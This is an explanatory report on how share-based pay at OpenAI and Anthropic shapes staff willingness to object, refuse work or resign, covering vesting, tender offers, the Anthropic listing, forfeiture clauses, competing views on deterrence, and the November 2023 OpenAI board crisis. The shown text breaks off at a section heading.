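# Large equity stakes and the willingness of AI lab staff to refuse

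## How AI lab staff are paid in shares and what dissent can cost them

Companies that build advanced AI systems pay their staff in salary and shares. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the shares have made many ordinary engineers and researchers rich. Some of them disagree with what their employer is doing, and may object inside the company, refuse a piece of work, criticise the company in public, or resign in protest. In this report, dissent covers all of these, and refusal means declining assigned work while still employed, alone or with others.

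In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a long public post accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly confirmed some of his claims and kept their jobs. Resigning and speaking out while employed put different amounts of money at risk because of the terms on which staff receive, sell and keep their shares.

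An employee's equity stake is all the shares, or rights to shares, that they hold in the company. The value at risk is the part of that stake they could lose through a given act of dissent. Secured wealth is money the company can no longer take back, such as the proceeds of shares already sold. Two equally wealthy colleagues could therefore lose very different amounts for the same act.

### From grant to exit agreement

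AI lab staff receive shares through a grant, a written promise made when they join and often topped up later, usually of options or restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is a right to buy a share at a set price, so the holder gains whatever the share is worth above that price. An RSU is a promise to give the holder a share once they have met certain conditions. Anthropic has granted both. Its outstanding options had an average purchase price of only $2.89, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in October 2026. Almost all the value of those options is therefore gain.

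OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors and staff could earn from it. Instead of ordinary shares, the subsidiary's employees received profit participation units, which were claims on part of its future profits and carried no shareholder vote. Since OpenAI had no profits to distribute, a unit was in practice worth whatever a buyer would pay for it in a sale that OpenAI organised. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. Conventional shares without the profit cap then replaced the units.

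Employees earn their shares by staying at the company, a process called vesting. Many grants start with a cliff, a first period of service (commonly a year at American technology companies) during which nothing vests. Employees who resign or are dismissed normally lose their unvested shares. Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years of service, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that they also depended on the company's registration for a stock market listing taking effect. Until November 2026, therefore, even an employee with three years of service did not yet own the shares these RSUs promised.

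The unvested part can be very large. Anthropic valued its outstanding options at $98.2bn in June 2026, after subtracting the purchase price. Of that, $50.1bn was vested and exercisable, so roughly half the value was still to be earned. These totals don't show how the options are spread across the workforce, as International Business Times UK points out.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because they have no public market and the company usually restricts who may buy them. *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (Axios, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic warned that it did not permit special-purpose vehicles (entities that outside investors set up to hold a particular company's shares) to buy its stock. Axios doubted that Anthropic would do much to enforce the rule. Staff who want cash mostly wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which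 they may sell shares at a set price to investors or to the company. If the company buys the shares with its own money, the sale is also a buyback. Employees may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any of them, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), which summarises reporting by The Information.

A stock market listing lets anyone buy the shares, but staff cannot sell everything on the first day, because a listing is normally followed by a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. Companies and their banks use lock-ups to stop a rush of insider selling from pushing down the price.

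A company may also ask a departing employee to sign an exit agreement, which can contain a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. A forfeiture clause, which the press often calls a clawback, lets the company cancel vested shares or buy them back cheaply. The two clauses are most powerful together, because an employee who criticises the company can then lose vested shares. OpenAI's exit papers combined them until a public outcry in May 2024.

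### How much staff have been able to sell

OpenAI has run share sales more often than Anthropic. It completed at least eight in the five years to June 2026, and employees received more than $9bn from them, according to a count by The Information that Wilson cites. Most of that money came from two sales, in November 2024 and October 2025. A tender offer was also pending in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. The largest sale so far was in August 2026. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) puts it at about $7bn and says OpenAI bought the shares with its own money, whereas investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank were the buyers in the previous two sales.

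| Sale | Amount | Price or company valuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5bn | $157bn valuation |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (its first) | Not reported | After a round at about $58bn |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6bn | $500bn valuation |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About $4.66bn | $25.91 a share |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7bn | $852bn valuation |

OpenAI's October 2025 share sale is the best documented. More than 600 current and former employees took part, and Mint, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the average at about $11m each. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10m to $30m because investors wanted more shares than employees could sell under the old limit, and about 75 people sold the full $30m. Together, those 75 sold about $2.25bn, a third of the total. The other sellers averaged a little over $8m, which is many years' salary even at a company that advertises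 some technical jobs at more than $500,000 a year.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* also reports that only employees who had held their shares for at least two years could sell, so this was the first chance for many who had joined after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Someone hired in 2024 could have no cash from shares while a colleague had $30m in the bank. If both objected to the same project, the newer employee would probably have more to fear from losing the job, even with far less wealth on paper.

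Anthropic's figures look larger still, but they are harder to interpret. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined value of about 5,300 employees' shares at $232bn when the company listed in November. The average of nearly $44m each is almost certainly a poor guide to what the typical employee holds. Anthropic had only about 940 staff at the end of 2024, and early joiners usually receive their shares at much lower prices. The seven co-founders also hold about 237 million shares each. If the $232bn includes their shares, they hold about $138bn of it at the listing price, and the average for everybody else drops to around $18m.

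### Anthropic has listed and OpenAI has not

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a public offering at $83 a share that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI filed draft listing papers confidentially in June, according to *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026). *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Its president, Greg Brockman, also spoke of 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. In late November OpenAI was still private, and its staff still depended on the company to arrange their share sales.

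Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Eligible employees could sell 10% of their locked-up shares from the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% once the company publishes its 2026 results in early 2027. The rest become available in steps that mostly depend on later quarterly results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* puts the last big release no later than 365 days after the prospectus, the document that sets out the terms of the offering. The co-founders must hold their shares until that release, except for the stock they sold in the offering and up to 29% that they may transfer from about mid-2027.

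The first-day release came to as many as 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how many of those shares staff sold, because ordinary employees do not have to report their trades. The release covered former as well as current employees, so resigning does not by itself make a holder wait longer to sell, although the agreements each person signed may add conditions.

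Selling will be slow even after the lock-up eases. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that once the 10% and 35% windows have passed, Anthropic's employees must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, a written schedule that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Most large technology companies apply this rule only to senior managers. Employees can set up a plan only during a five-day window around the quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the SEC's minimum. The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, but it also means that an employee who falls out with the company over a decision cannot immediately sell the remaining shares and then speak freely, and the stake stays exposed for months unless a plan is already running.

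Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provides for Class E shares, which go to employees other than the co-founders. These shares carry votes on certain limited matters but have no economic rights.

### Four ways to lose money

The harshest loss is the cancellation of vested shares, because the employee has already earned them. A company can cancel them only if a written term gives it that power. Such a term can apply when a former employee criticises the company after promising silence, or when a departing employee refuses to sign the exit agreement. Some share plans also allow cancellation after dismissal for serious misconduct. Without such a term, an employee can resign and criticise the company without risking the cancellation of vested shares.

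Losing unvested shares is far more routine. Anyone who leaves loses them, whether they quit in protest or to move to another city. An employee who refuses work but stays loses them only if fired. The value of unvested shares also overstates what a departing employee gives up, because the shares are payment for work not yet done and the next employer will offer shares of its own. Meta offered some top researchers packages worth $300m during 2025, according to Mint. People with offers like that could lose nothing by leaving.

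Staff excluded from a sale keep their shares but cannot turn them into cash for the time being, and they may also face a tax bill. A company can threaten exclusion only while it decides who may take part in a sale, so the threat still matters at OpenAI but is fading at Anthropic. Both companies have been fairly lenient recently. Former employees could sell in OpenAI's sales of October 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic's sale of April 2026 was open to selected shareholders, including former staff. Exclusion can even leave the holder better off. Anyone who missed Anthropic's April sale at $25.91 a share and still held the stock in November had shares worth more than three times as much at the offering price. But nobody could have counted on that in April, and a person with a mortgage and no savings may reasonably prefer the cash.

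Dissent could also lower the share price, which would shrink the dissenter's whole stake, vested and unvested. Unlike the other losses, this one falls on every shareholder, so colleagues may resent the objector. But one person's refusal rarely moves the price, because the public seldom hears of it and the company can usually give the task to someone else. Prices also swing for reasons unrelated to dissent. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 four sessions later, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* links the early drop to fear of insider selling and a weak market for technology stocks. When the shares fell another 8% the next day, Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, pointed to inflation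 figures and new tariffs. A refusal by hundreds of staff at once could move the price, since investors might then doubt that the company could do its work.

The table sets the main forms of dissent against these losses, with a quiet resignation included for comparison.

| Act | Loss of vested shares | Loss of unvested shares | Exclusion from a sale | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting internally | Very unlikely | Only after dismissal | Possible if the company picks the sellers | Very unlikely |
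| Refusing work while staying | Only if the terms allow it after dismissal | Only after dismissal | Possible if the company picks the sellers | Rare for one person |
| Criticising in public while staying | Only if the terms allow it | Only after dismissal | Possible if the company picks the sellers | Possible, usually small |
| Resigning quietly | Only if keeping them requires a signature | Certain | Depends on whether former staff may sell | Very unlikely |
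| Resigning and then criticising | Possible under a forfeiture clause | Certain | Possible if the company picks the sellers | Possible, usually small |

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an employee has $8m in vested shares that she has not sold, $6m in unvested shares, and $5m in the bank from an earlier tender offer. Her equity stake is $14m and her secured wealth is $5m. These numbers and the probabilities below are made up for illustration.

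If she resigns quietly, she loses the unvested shares and nothing else, so the cost is $6m.

If she resigns and then criticises the company, she loses the same $6m and also runs a risk with the vested shares. Put the chance that the company cancels them at 20%. The expected cost is then

$6m + (0.20 × $8m) = $7.6m.

Speaking out raises her average loss from leaving by $1.6m, to $7.6m. This average is a little misleading because she will lose either $6m or the whole $14m, and a cautious person may care much more about the larger loss than its 20% probability suggests. A forfeiture clause can therefore keep people quiet even if the company rarely uses it.

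Now suppose that she stays and refuses a piece of work. Assume a 10% chance of dismissal, which would cost her the unvested shares, and assume that her refusal knocks 5% off the share price. The expected cost is roughly

(0.10 × $6m) + (0.05 × $14m) = $0.6m + $0.7m = $1.3m.

(This counts the fall in the price of her unvested shares even if she loses them, but correcting for that changes the result by only about $30,000.) Refusing costs her less than a quarter of what a quiet resignation would. On these assumptions, refusing would cost more than resigning only if the chance of dismissal were above 90%.

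More than half of the $1.3m comes from the fall in the share price, which is the least plausible assumption in the example. Without it, the expected cost of refusing is $0.6m. But the estimate omits slower penalties short of dismissal, such as smaller grants in later years or a stalled career. These might well matter more to her than a small risk of losing her job.

In the example, the cost of dissent also depends heavily on when she can sell her shares. If she could sell all $8m of her vested shares before resigning, the company would have none left to cancel, and the expected cost of leaving and then criticising it would fall from $7.6m to $6m. If a lock-up let her sell only a tenth of them, the expected cost would still be about $7.4m. However many vested shares she sold, she would still lose the $6m that she has yet to earn. These sums grow in proportion to the stake, so they would be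 higher at a company that gave larger grants to fewer people.

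## Three views of what large stakes do to dissent

A large equity stake gives its holder more to lose by dissenting, but it can also make the holder rich enough to accept the loss. People who write about AI lab staff have drawn three conclusions. The deterrence view is that staff with a lot to lose keep quiet. The independence view is that staff who have sold enough shares no longer need the job and can say what they think. The conviction view is that the shares change little, because people join and stay for other reasons. Most of this debate is in forum posts, newsletters and news reports, and some of the participants hold such shares themselves.

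### Why stakes might keep people quiet

The clearest case for the deterrence view is *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (Scholl, 2024), a short essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Scholl argues that AI companies must get the basics right even if advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, and that they are mostly failing to, with pay as his example. Nearly all staff at these companies receive a substantial part of their pay in shares, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Those shares would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so the staff responsible for warning of danger could lose huge sums by doing so. Scholl proposes paying them in cash instead.

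A risk evaluator's verdict could move the share price by holding up a major release, while an ordinary engineer's refusal rarely moves it. If an evaluator holds $14m in shares and a halted release takes 10% off the price, reporting the danger would cost her $1.4m even if nobody at the company punished her.

The argument applies even if evaluators are neither greedy nor dishonest. Test results for a new model are seldom clear, so somebody has to judge whether a worrying result points to real danger or to a flaw in the test. An honest person with $14m at stake may find the reassuring explanation slightly more convincing. For much the same reason, American federal judges must step aside from cases involving companies whose shares they own.

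Some shareholders partly accept this argument. Joe Carlsmith, who was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) that holding shares could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. His answer was to keep his lifestyle and commitments modest enough that he would stay comfortable if he left or the shares lost value, though he admitted that some risk of distortion would remain.

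### The proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash

Scholl's essay drew a long discussion, and some of the objections have aged better than others.

One objection was the cost of paying staff entirely in cash. A commenter estimated that a mid-level engineer or researcher at a large lab earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. Replacing those shares with cash for a thousand such people would cost roughly an extra $600m a year. Others pointed out that Scholl had proposed paying only risk evaluators in cash. At the same rates, doing so for fifty evaluators would cost about an extra $30m a year.

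Another commenter suggested that companies pay in shares because they lack the cash. The reply was that a successful company can sell more shares to investors and pay its staff with the proceeds. OpenAI's August 2026 buyback weakened the objection further, because it cost more than eleven times the $600m in the estimate.

Recruitment is a harder problem. The company would have to define who counts as an evaluator, and a commenter expected the pay difference to make people more reluctant to enter or leave the role. The rise in share prices since then has made recruitment much harder. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) calculates that an employee who received $100,000 in Anthropic shares in 2023 held about $23m on paper by August 2026. A colleague who took the $100,000 in cash would have missed almost all of that gain. Nobody could have promised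 it in 2023, but recruits now know it happened, and many of the people best able to judge a new model could earn shares by building one instead. Cash-only jobs might attract people who care unusually little about money, which would suit the work, but there may not be enough of them.

The commenter who knew the proposal best worried instead that colleagues might take a warning less seriously if the person giving it will not lose money too, and that evaluators on different pay from everyone else are more likely to look like outsiders. Someone replied that a company should act on the size of the risk, under rules it wrote beforehand, and that its procedure is already broken if the evaluator's personal sacrifice changes the outcome. The commenter agreed with this ideal but did not expect companies to reach it, and still favoured cash.

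Alternatively, a company could pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right and then award a huge prize, but that would exclude good candidates with no other income. It could also issue "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI safely made the world much better. Someone outside the company would have to decide when that had happened.

Paying evaluators in cash would solve only part of the problem Scholl describes. They could still lose their jobs, and anyone who transferred from another team would keep shares from the old role unless the company let them sell. The executives who receive their warnings would also still hold shares. One commenter asked whether the danger comes mainly from evaluators who stay silent or from companies that don't listen. If it comes from companies that don't listen, changing evaluators' pay does little.

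### Why money might free people to object

Someone with $10m in the bank can risk a dispute with an employer far more easily than someone who depends on next month's salary. *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*, the introduction to a February 2026 podcast episode, similarly argues that AI staff do not desperately need more money, and that this changes what might lead them to quit. *Researchers United*, written by a venture capitalist and published by the Brookings Institution in early 2025, makes the more ambitious argument that technical staff have less reason than executives to maximise the share price at all costs, and may be more willing to make sacrifices for their values.

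Most of the Brookings argument, however, depends on how few people can build a leading model. An AI technologist had told the venture capitalist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make one, and a lab that loses such people may not recover. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, relies on this scarcity even more. It argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out together, the company would want to negotiate regardless of what the law required. The post imagines OpenAI ordering its researchers to build a type of model that is harder to monitor. The researchers could refuse together, and if managers warned that Anthropic would build it first, they could ask friends at Anthropic to strike as well.

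Being hard to replace makes a dissenter less likely to be punished, while savings make the punishment easier to live with. A famous researcher in her first month is hard to replace but has no savings from the job. A long-serving recruiter who sold shares in 2025 may have the savings, but the company could replace him within weeks. The independence view is right only if savings have an effect of their own, and much of the writing about powerful AI researchers doesn't distinguish the two.

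This view also depends on staff having turned their shares into cash. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, said publicly that the leading labs were overvalued, and urged his former colleagues to sell whenever a tender offer allowed it. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reports that Ho still held about $700,000 in shares that he couldn't sell until OpenAI had listed and the lock-up had ended. The shares were a large part of his net worth, and he said he was stressed about them.

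Ho is a small counterexample to the deterrence view, since he talked down his own shares while he could not sell them. But he was questioning the company's valuation, not its safety, and he had already left. His new business also sells training data for work he says AI models still do badly, so he had a commercial reason to point out their weaknesses.

The timing of resignations gives the independence view some support. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) contrasts Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested, with earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google. According to Axios, those researchers had worked for years and had presumably vested. If so, they may have left once they could afford to. But they may also have stayed quiet until then to keep their unvested shares, and we can't tell which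 explanation is right without knowing when their doubts began.

It is also unclear how much money would make someone feel free to object. Exame reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over part of their work, and want to secure their finances before that happens. Someone who thinks this way may put off an objection until the next share sale, and then until the one after. Even OpenAI's largest sellers sometimes had shares left. Tech Brew reports that some people who reached the $30m limit in October 2025 put remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction.

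### Why shares might matter little

Drake Thomas, who works on training Anthropic's models and holds its shares, has defended the conviction view from his own experience. He wrote on LessWrong that the effect of Anthropic's commercial success on his shares makes up "a tiny tiny fraction" of the pressure on his judgement. He thinks he is also biased by the people around him, his secure and prestigious job, the fear of saying something wrong or hurtful, and the pleasure of being in the know. If he is right, paying him in cash instead of shares would leave most of his biases in place.

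Thomas added that readers were entitled not to believe him. People often misjudge what influences them, and someone swayed by their shares might sincerely write the same thing.

In the discussion of Holden Karnofsky's *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), Scholl suggested that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, replied that selling her shares would hardly change his conflict of interest, because he would still be married to the president of an AI company, "equity or no". That is a good reason not to expect much from selling, but it doesn't show that the shares have no effect of their own.

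Other staff stay mainly because of what they believe would happen without them. In *The Singularity Paradox*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero says every AI company has some employees who would rather do almost anything else but believe that AI will kill everyone unless they help build it, and others who are convinced they are building humanity's salvation. Neither group would necessarily leave if the shares became worthless. Carlsmith joined Anthropic for a less dramatic version of the same reason. He thought working there might be the best way he could help the arrival of advanced AI go well.

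Conviction can also lead people to leave a company. 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article, discusses New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By its account, they knew about the dangers when they joined, and some joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. The interviews covered only people who had left, so they would not have included anyone who lost the same trust but stayed for the shares.

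Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that outside criticism works partly because companies fear their staff will conclude they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. Companies would have little reason to worry about their staff's good opinion if shares held staff firmly in place.

Frequent moves between labs are weaker evidence, because rivals also pay enormous sums and a researcher can follow her principles and the money at the same time. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers keep changing employers despite enormous pay, and that they choose among companies with different cultures and missions. Fortune (2026) reports that young labs such as Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, have struggled to keep staff, likely because they cannot offer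 many employees the cash packages that Meta, Google DeepMind or OpenAI can.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern about new hires who come for the pay rather than the mission, according to Exame, which credits the story to Axios. The Next Web called this a strange complaint from the company that pays the most. Anthropic has grown so fast that most of its staff have probably joined since 2024, when its shares were already very valuable. The conviction view may therefore describe early employees better than recent ones.

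Belief in the mission can make the share price matter more. Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give half his shares to charity. He says Anthropic matches such gifts three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half their shares, and one to one for later employees, on up to a quarter. If an early employee with $10m in shares pledged half, charities would receive $20m with the match. If Anthropic matches in shares, a 10% fall in the price would cost her $0.5m and the charities $2m. If she cared about those charities as much as her own bank balance, she would have more reason to protect the share price than a colleague who kept everything.

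### The case that share pay makes staff careful

Companies in most industries defend paying staff in shares by saying it gives them a reason to care about the firm's long-run success. For an AI lab, the argument would be that a disaster would ruin the company, so employees with shares have a strong interest in preventing one. Public statements of this argument by the labs are hard to find. One of the later commenters on Scholl's essay came close to it, warning that people who receive all their pay up front no longer have a stake in how the future turns out. The commenter also pointed to American banking law before the 1930s, which made bankers personally liable when their banks failed.

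The weakness of the argument is that shareholders can lose no more than their shares. Suppose an employee holds $10m in shares, and a new model will raise their value by 20% if all goes well and wipe them out if it causes a disaster. If the chance of disaster is p, her average gain from the release is

(1 − p) × $2m − p × $10m.

At a 1% chance of disaster, she gains $1.88m on average. Her shares give her a financial reason to oppose the release only if the chance is above one in six. Most people would want to stop a release at a much lower chance if the disaster would also kill or injure strangers, but the value of her shares doesn't reflect that harm. The argument weakens further as a lock-up nears its end, because an employee who can sell next month has little financial interest in what happens in five years. A disaster that killed everyone would be just as bad for people without shares,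 so owning them adds no reason to prevent it.

Bankers' personal liability worked differently because they could lose more than they had invested, which isn't true of ordinary share pay. Share pay probably does encourage staff to avoid scandals and failures that would hurt the company itself. That is useful, but Scholl worries more about other dangers.

### One employee at different times

The deterrence and independence views can both be right about the same person. What she stands to lose, compared with what she has safely in the bank, changes over a career. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters less the more money a person already has. On one common version of that assumption, the loss she feels from resigning is

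ln(1 + V / W),

where V is her value at risk and W is her secured wealth. The formula ignores her future salary and any vested shares that she hasn't sold. The table applies it to an invented engineer who is thinking of resigning in protest and would lose only her unvested shares.

| Point in her career | Secured wealth | Unvested shares | Felt loss from resigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of her first year | $0.5m | $6m | 2.6 |
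| After a large tender offer | $10m | $4m | 0.3 |
| After a new grant and a rise in the share price | $10m | $40m | 1.6 |

In the employee's first year, her unvested shares are worth twelve times everything else she has, and the deterrence view fits her well. After the tender offer, the loss she would feel from resigning is about an eighth as large. Then the company gives her a new grant and the share price rises, and that felt loss grows nearly fivefold, although she is richer than she has ever been.

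Her employer decides how large her new grants are and, while it remains private, when staff may sell. Another large grant that vests over four years would give a wealthy employee a strong reason to keep quiet, so a company that wanted her silence would not need to threaten her. Companies make such grants mainly to stop rivals from hiring their people, but the effect on dissent is the same whatever the motive.

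The formula is a rough guide because it treats everyone as equally attached to money. According to the conviction view, many staff give the result, whether 0.3 or 2.6, little weight compared with what they think is right.

### Where the views part

Evidence could distinguish between the three views, but silence alone is not enough, because a quiet employee may fear for her shares, agree with the company, or be waiting for the next share sale.

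The largest collective action by staff at an AI lab came in November 2023, when most OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless Sam Altman, the dismissed chief executive, returned. If the pending share sale motivated them, large stakes can produce mass defiance as well as silence, but here the defiance supported the executive who seemed likely to protect the share price. The episode would fit the conviction view better if employees acted out of loyalty to Altman or distrust of the board.

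The deterrence view applies more strongly to former employees if a company can take back their vested shares. After an outcry in 2024 over exit papers that threatened vested shares, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce those terms (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). If such terms are now rare or unenforceable, a former employee with vested shares mostly has to fear a fall in their price.

Companies outside AI have paid staff in shares for decades, so researchers can check whether employees with large unvested holdings stay longer and report wrongdoing less often. If there is a clear effect, it probably applies to AI researchers too, however strongly they feel about their work.

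Rich staff may dissent anyway. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies, and *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports a case in which staff pressure worked. These episodes count against a simple version of the deterrence view. To choose between the independence and conviction views, one would also need to know whether the people who spoke up had already sold their shares.

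The views also differ on what would happen if AI systems did more of the work and a smaller staff held larger stakes. On the deterrence view, each remaining employee would have more to lose. On the independence view, that might not matter if they could sell their shares regularly, and they would be safer still if the company could not replace them, though a company that can automate research may be able to. Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff organise around the fear of being replaced, because it might attract colleagues who have no particular interest in AI safety.

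## Whether money moved OpenAI's staff in November 2023

In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to resign unless the company reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive its board had just dismissed. The threat came in the last weeks of a share sale that could have brought many of them more than a million dollars each, and Altman's dismissal had put that sale in doubt. Some staff later said that money was one of the reasons for the threat. Others gave reasons that would have applied even if they had owned no shares.

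### Five days

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman over a video call. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder. The other three, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, did not work there. The four announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave no examples. They also removed the president, Greg Brockman, as a director. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

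Altman's allies spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. On Sunday the board instead hired an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and staff responded with middle-finger emojis on the company's Slack, according to The Wall Street Journal's podcast series *Artificial* (2024). Overnight Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research team.

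Staff sent their letter to the board on Monday. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quotes the letter at length. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and follow Altman to Microsoft, and that they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever signed too, three days after telling Altman he was fired. On Tuesday evening OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. Toner and McCauley left the board.

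### The share sale

In October 2023 the venture capital firm Thrive Capital agreed to lead a tender offer for shares held by OpenAI's staff. The offer valued OpenAI at $86bn, almost three times the $29bn valuation at which Thrive had invested earlier that year, according to Fortune (2023).

The sale was in its final stages when the board dismissed Altman, but Thrive had not yet sent the money. WebJosh's *OpenAI Investors Press Company's Board To Bring Back Sam Altman As CEO* reports that Thrive made clear to OpenAI that his departure would affect Thrive's next steps. On Saturday The Information reported that the sale was in doubt. Three former employees who had planned to take part said they now expected either no sale or a lower price.

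By Saturday night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. Those efforts failed on Sunday. So when staff signed the letter on Monday, they had good reason to think the sale depended on Altman's return. After Microsoft's announcement, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis wrote that the sale would not happen. It called the staff's profit participation units, which OpenAI issued at the time instead of ordinary shares, "now worthless".

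Altman's return revived the sale at the same valuation. TipRanks, summarising Bloomberg, reports that some investors had dropped out but others wanted enough shares to make up for them. *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) reports that OpenAI also gave staff an extra month to decide whether to sell.

There seems to be no public figure for how much a typical seller stood to receive, so the table divides the two reported totals by three possible numbers of sellers. The Information put the sale at up to $1bn of stock, and conceivably more, but some of that stock could have come from existing investors. TBPN Digest (2025) mentions an employee tender of $500m, of which Thrive took $400m, and dates it to August 2023. This may be an earlier sale or the same one with the wrong date.

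| Number of sellers | Average if they sold $500m | Average if they sold $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | $1.7m | $3.3m |
| 500 | $1.0m | $2.0m |
| 770 | $0.6m | $1.3m |

An average of $1m to $3m seems likely, well below the $11m average for sellers in OpenAI's October 2025 sale. The money was probably spread very unevenly. Long-serving researchers might have expected several million dollars, and many recent hires nothing. If OpenAI applied the same two-year holding rule as in 2025, anyone who had joined since late 2021 could expect no cash from the tender.

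Recent hires still had money at stake, because the tender price also set the value of the units they kept. If we ignore the details of how the units worked, a holding worth $3m at an $86bn valuation would be worth about $1m at $29bn, and might be worth nothing if most of the staff left for Microsoft. Staff as a whole therefore stood to lose much more than the cash on offer that winter.

### What staff said about the money

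The most direct evidence comes from interviews that Business Insider published a few weeks later. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes one employee who told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". Business Insider also reported that a group of long-serving staff, who had the most money and influence at stake, had drafted the letter. The interviews were few and anonymous, so we can't tell from them how many of the 747 signatories thought the same way.

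Keach Hagey, one of the Wall Street Journal reporters who reconstructed the episode, gave loyalty as her first reason for the staff's support of Altman. She said they found him inspiring, believed they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology, and were enjoying it. She then cited the tender offer, saying that staff "were all about to become very rich".

Some of the people who worked most closely with Altman had lost confidence in him, though loyalty could still have been strong among those who rarely dealt with him directly. Before the dismissal, Sutskever gave the board a list of about 20 incidents in which he believed Altman had misled executives. Other senior executives had separately complained that Altman was setting people against each other. Mira Murati, then the technology chief and briefly his replacement, later testified that he was "creating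 chaos" and was sometimes deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Most staff knew little of this, because the board didn't tell them. When employees at a company meeting asked whether they would ever find out what Altman had done, Sutskever said no. Altman and Brockman, however, reportedly phoned staff to say there had been "an evil coup". This account is second-hand, from McCauley's testimony that board members had heard reports of the calls (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

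The board's silence explains why staff didn't trust its decision, and it may also have made their shares a stronger influence on them. An employee with a detailed account of Altman's conduct would have had to weigh it against the consequences of losing him. Without one, she could take the side that protected her money and not feel that she had ignored evidence. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from Hagey's later book, likewise says the board failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go.

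### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

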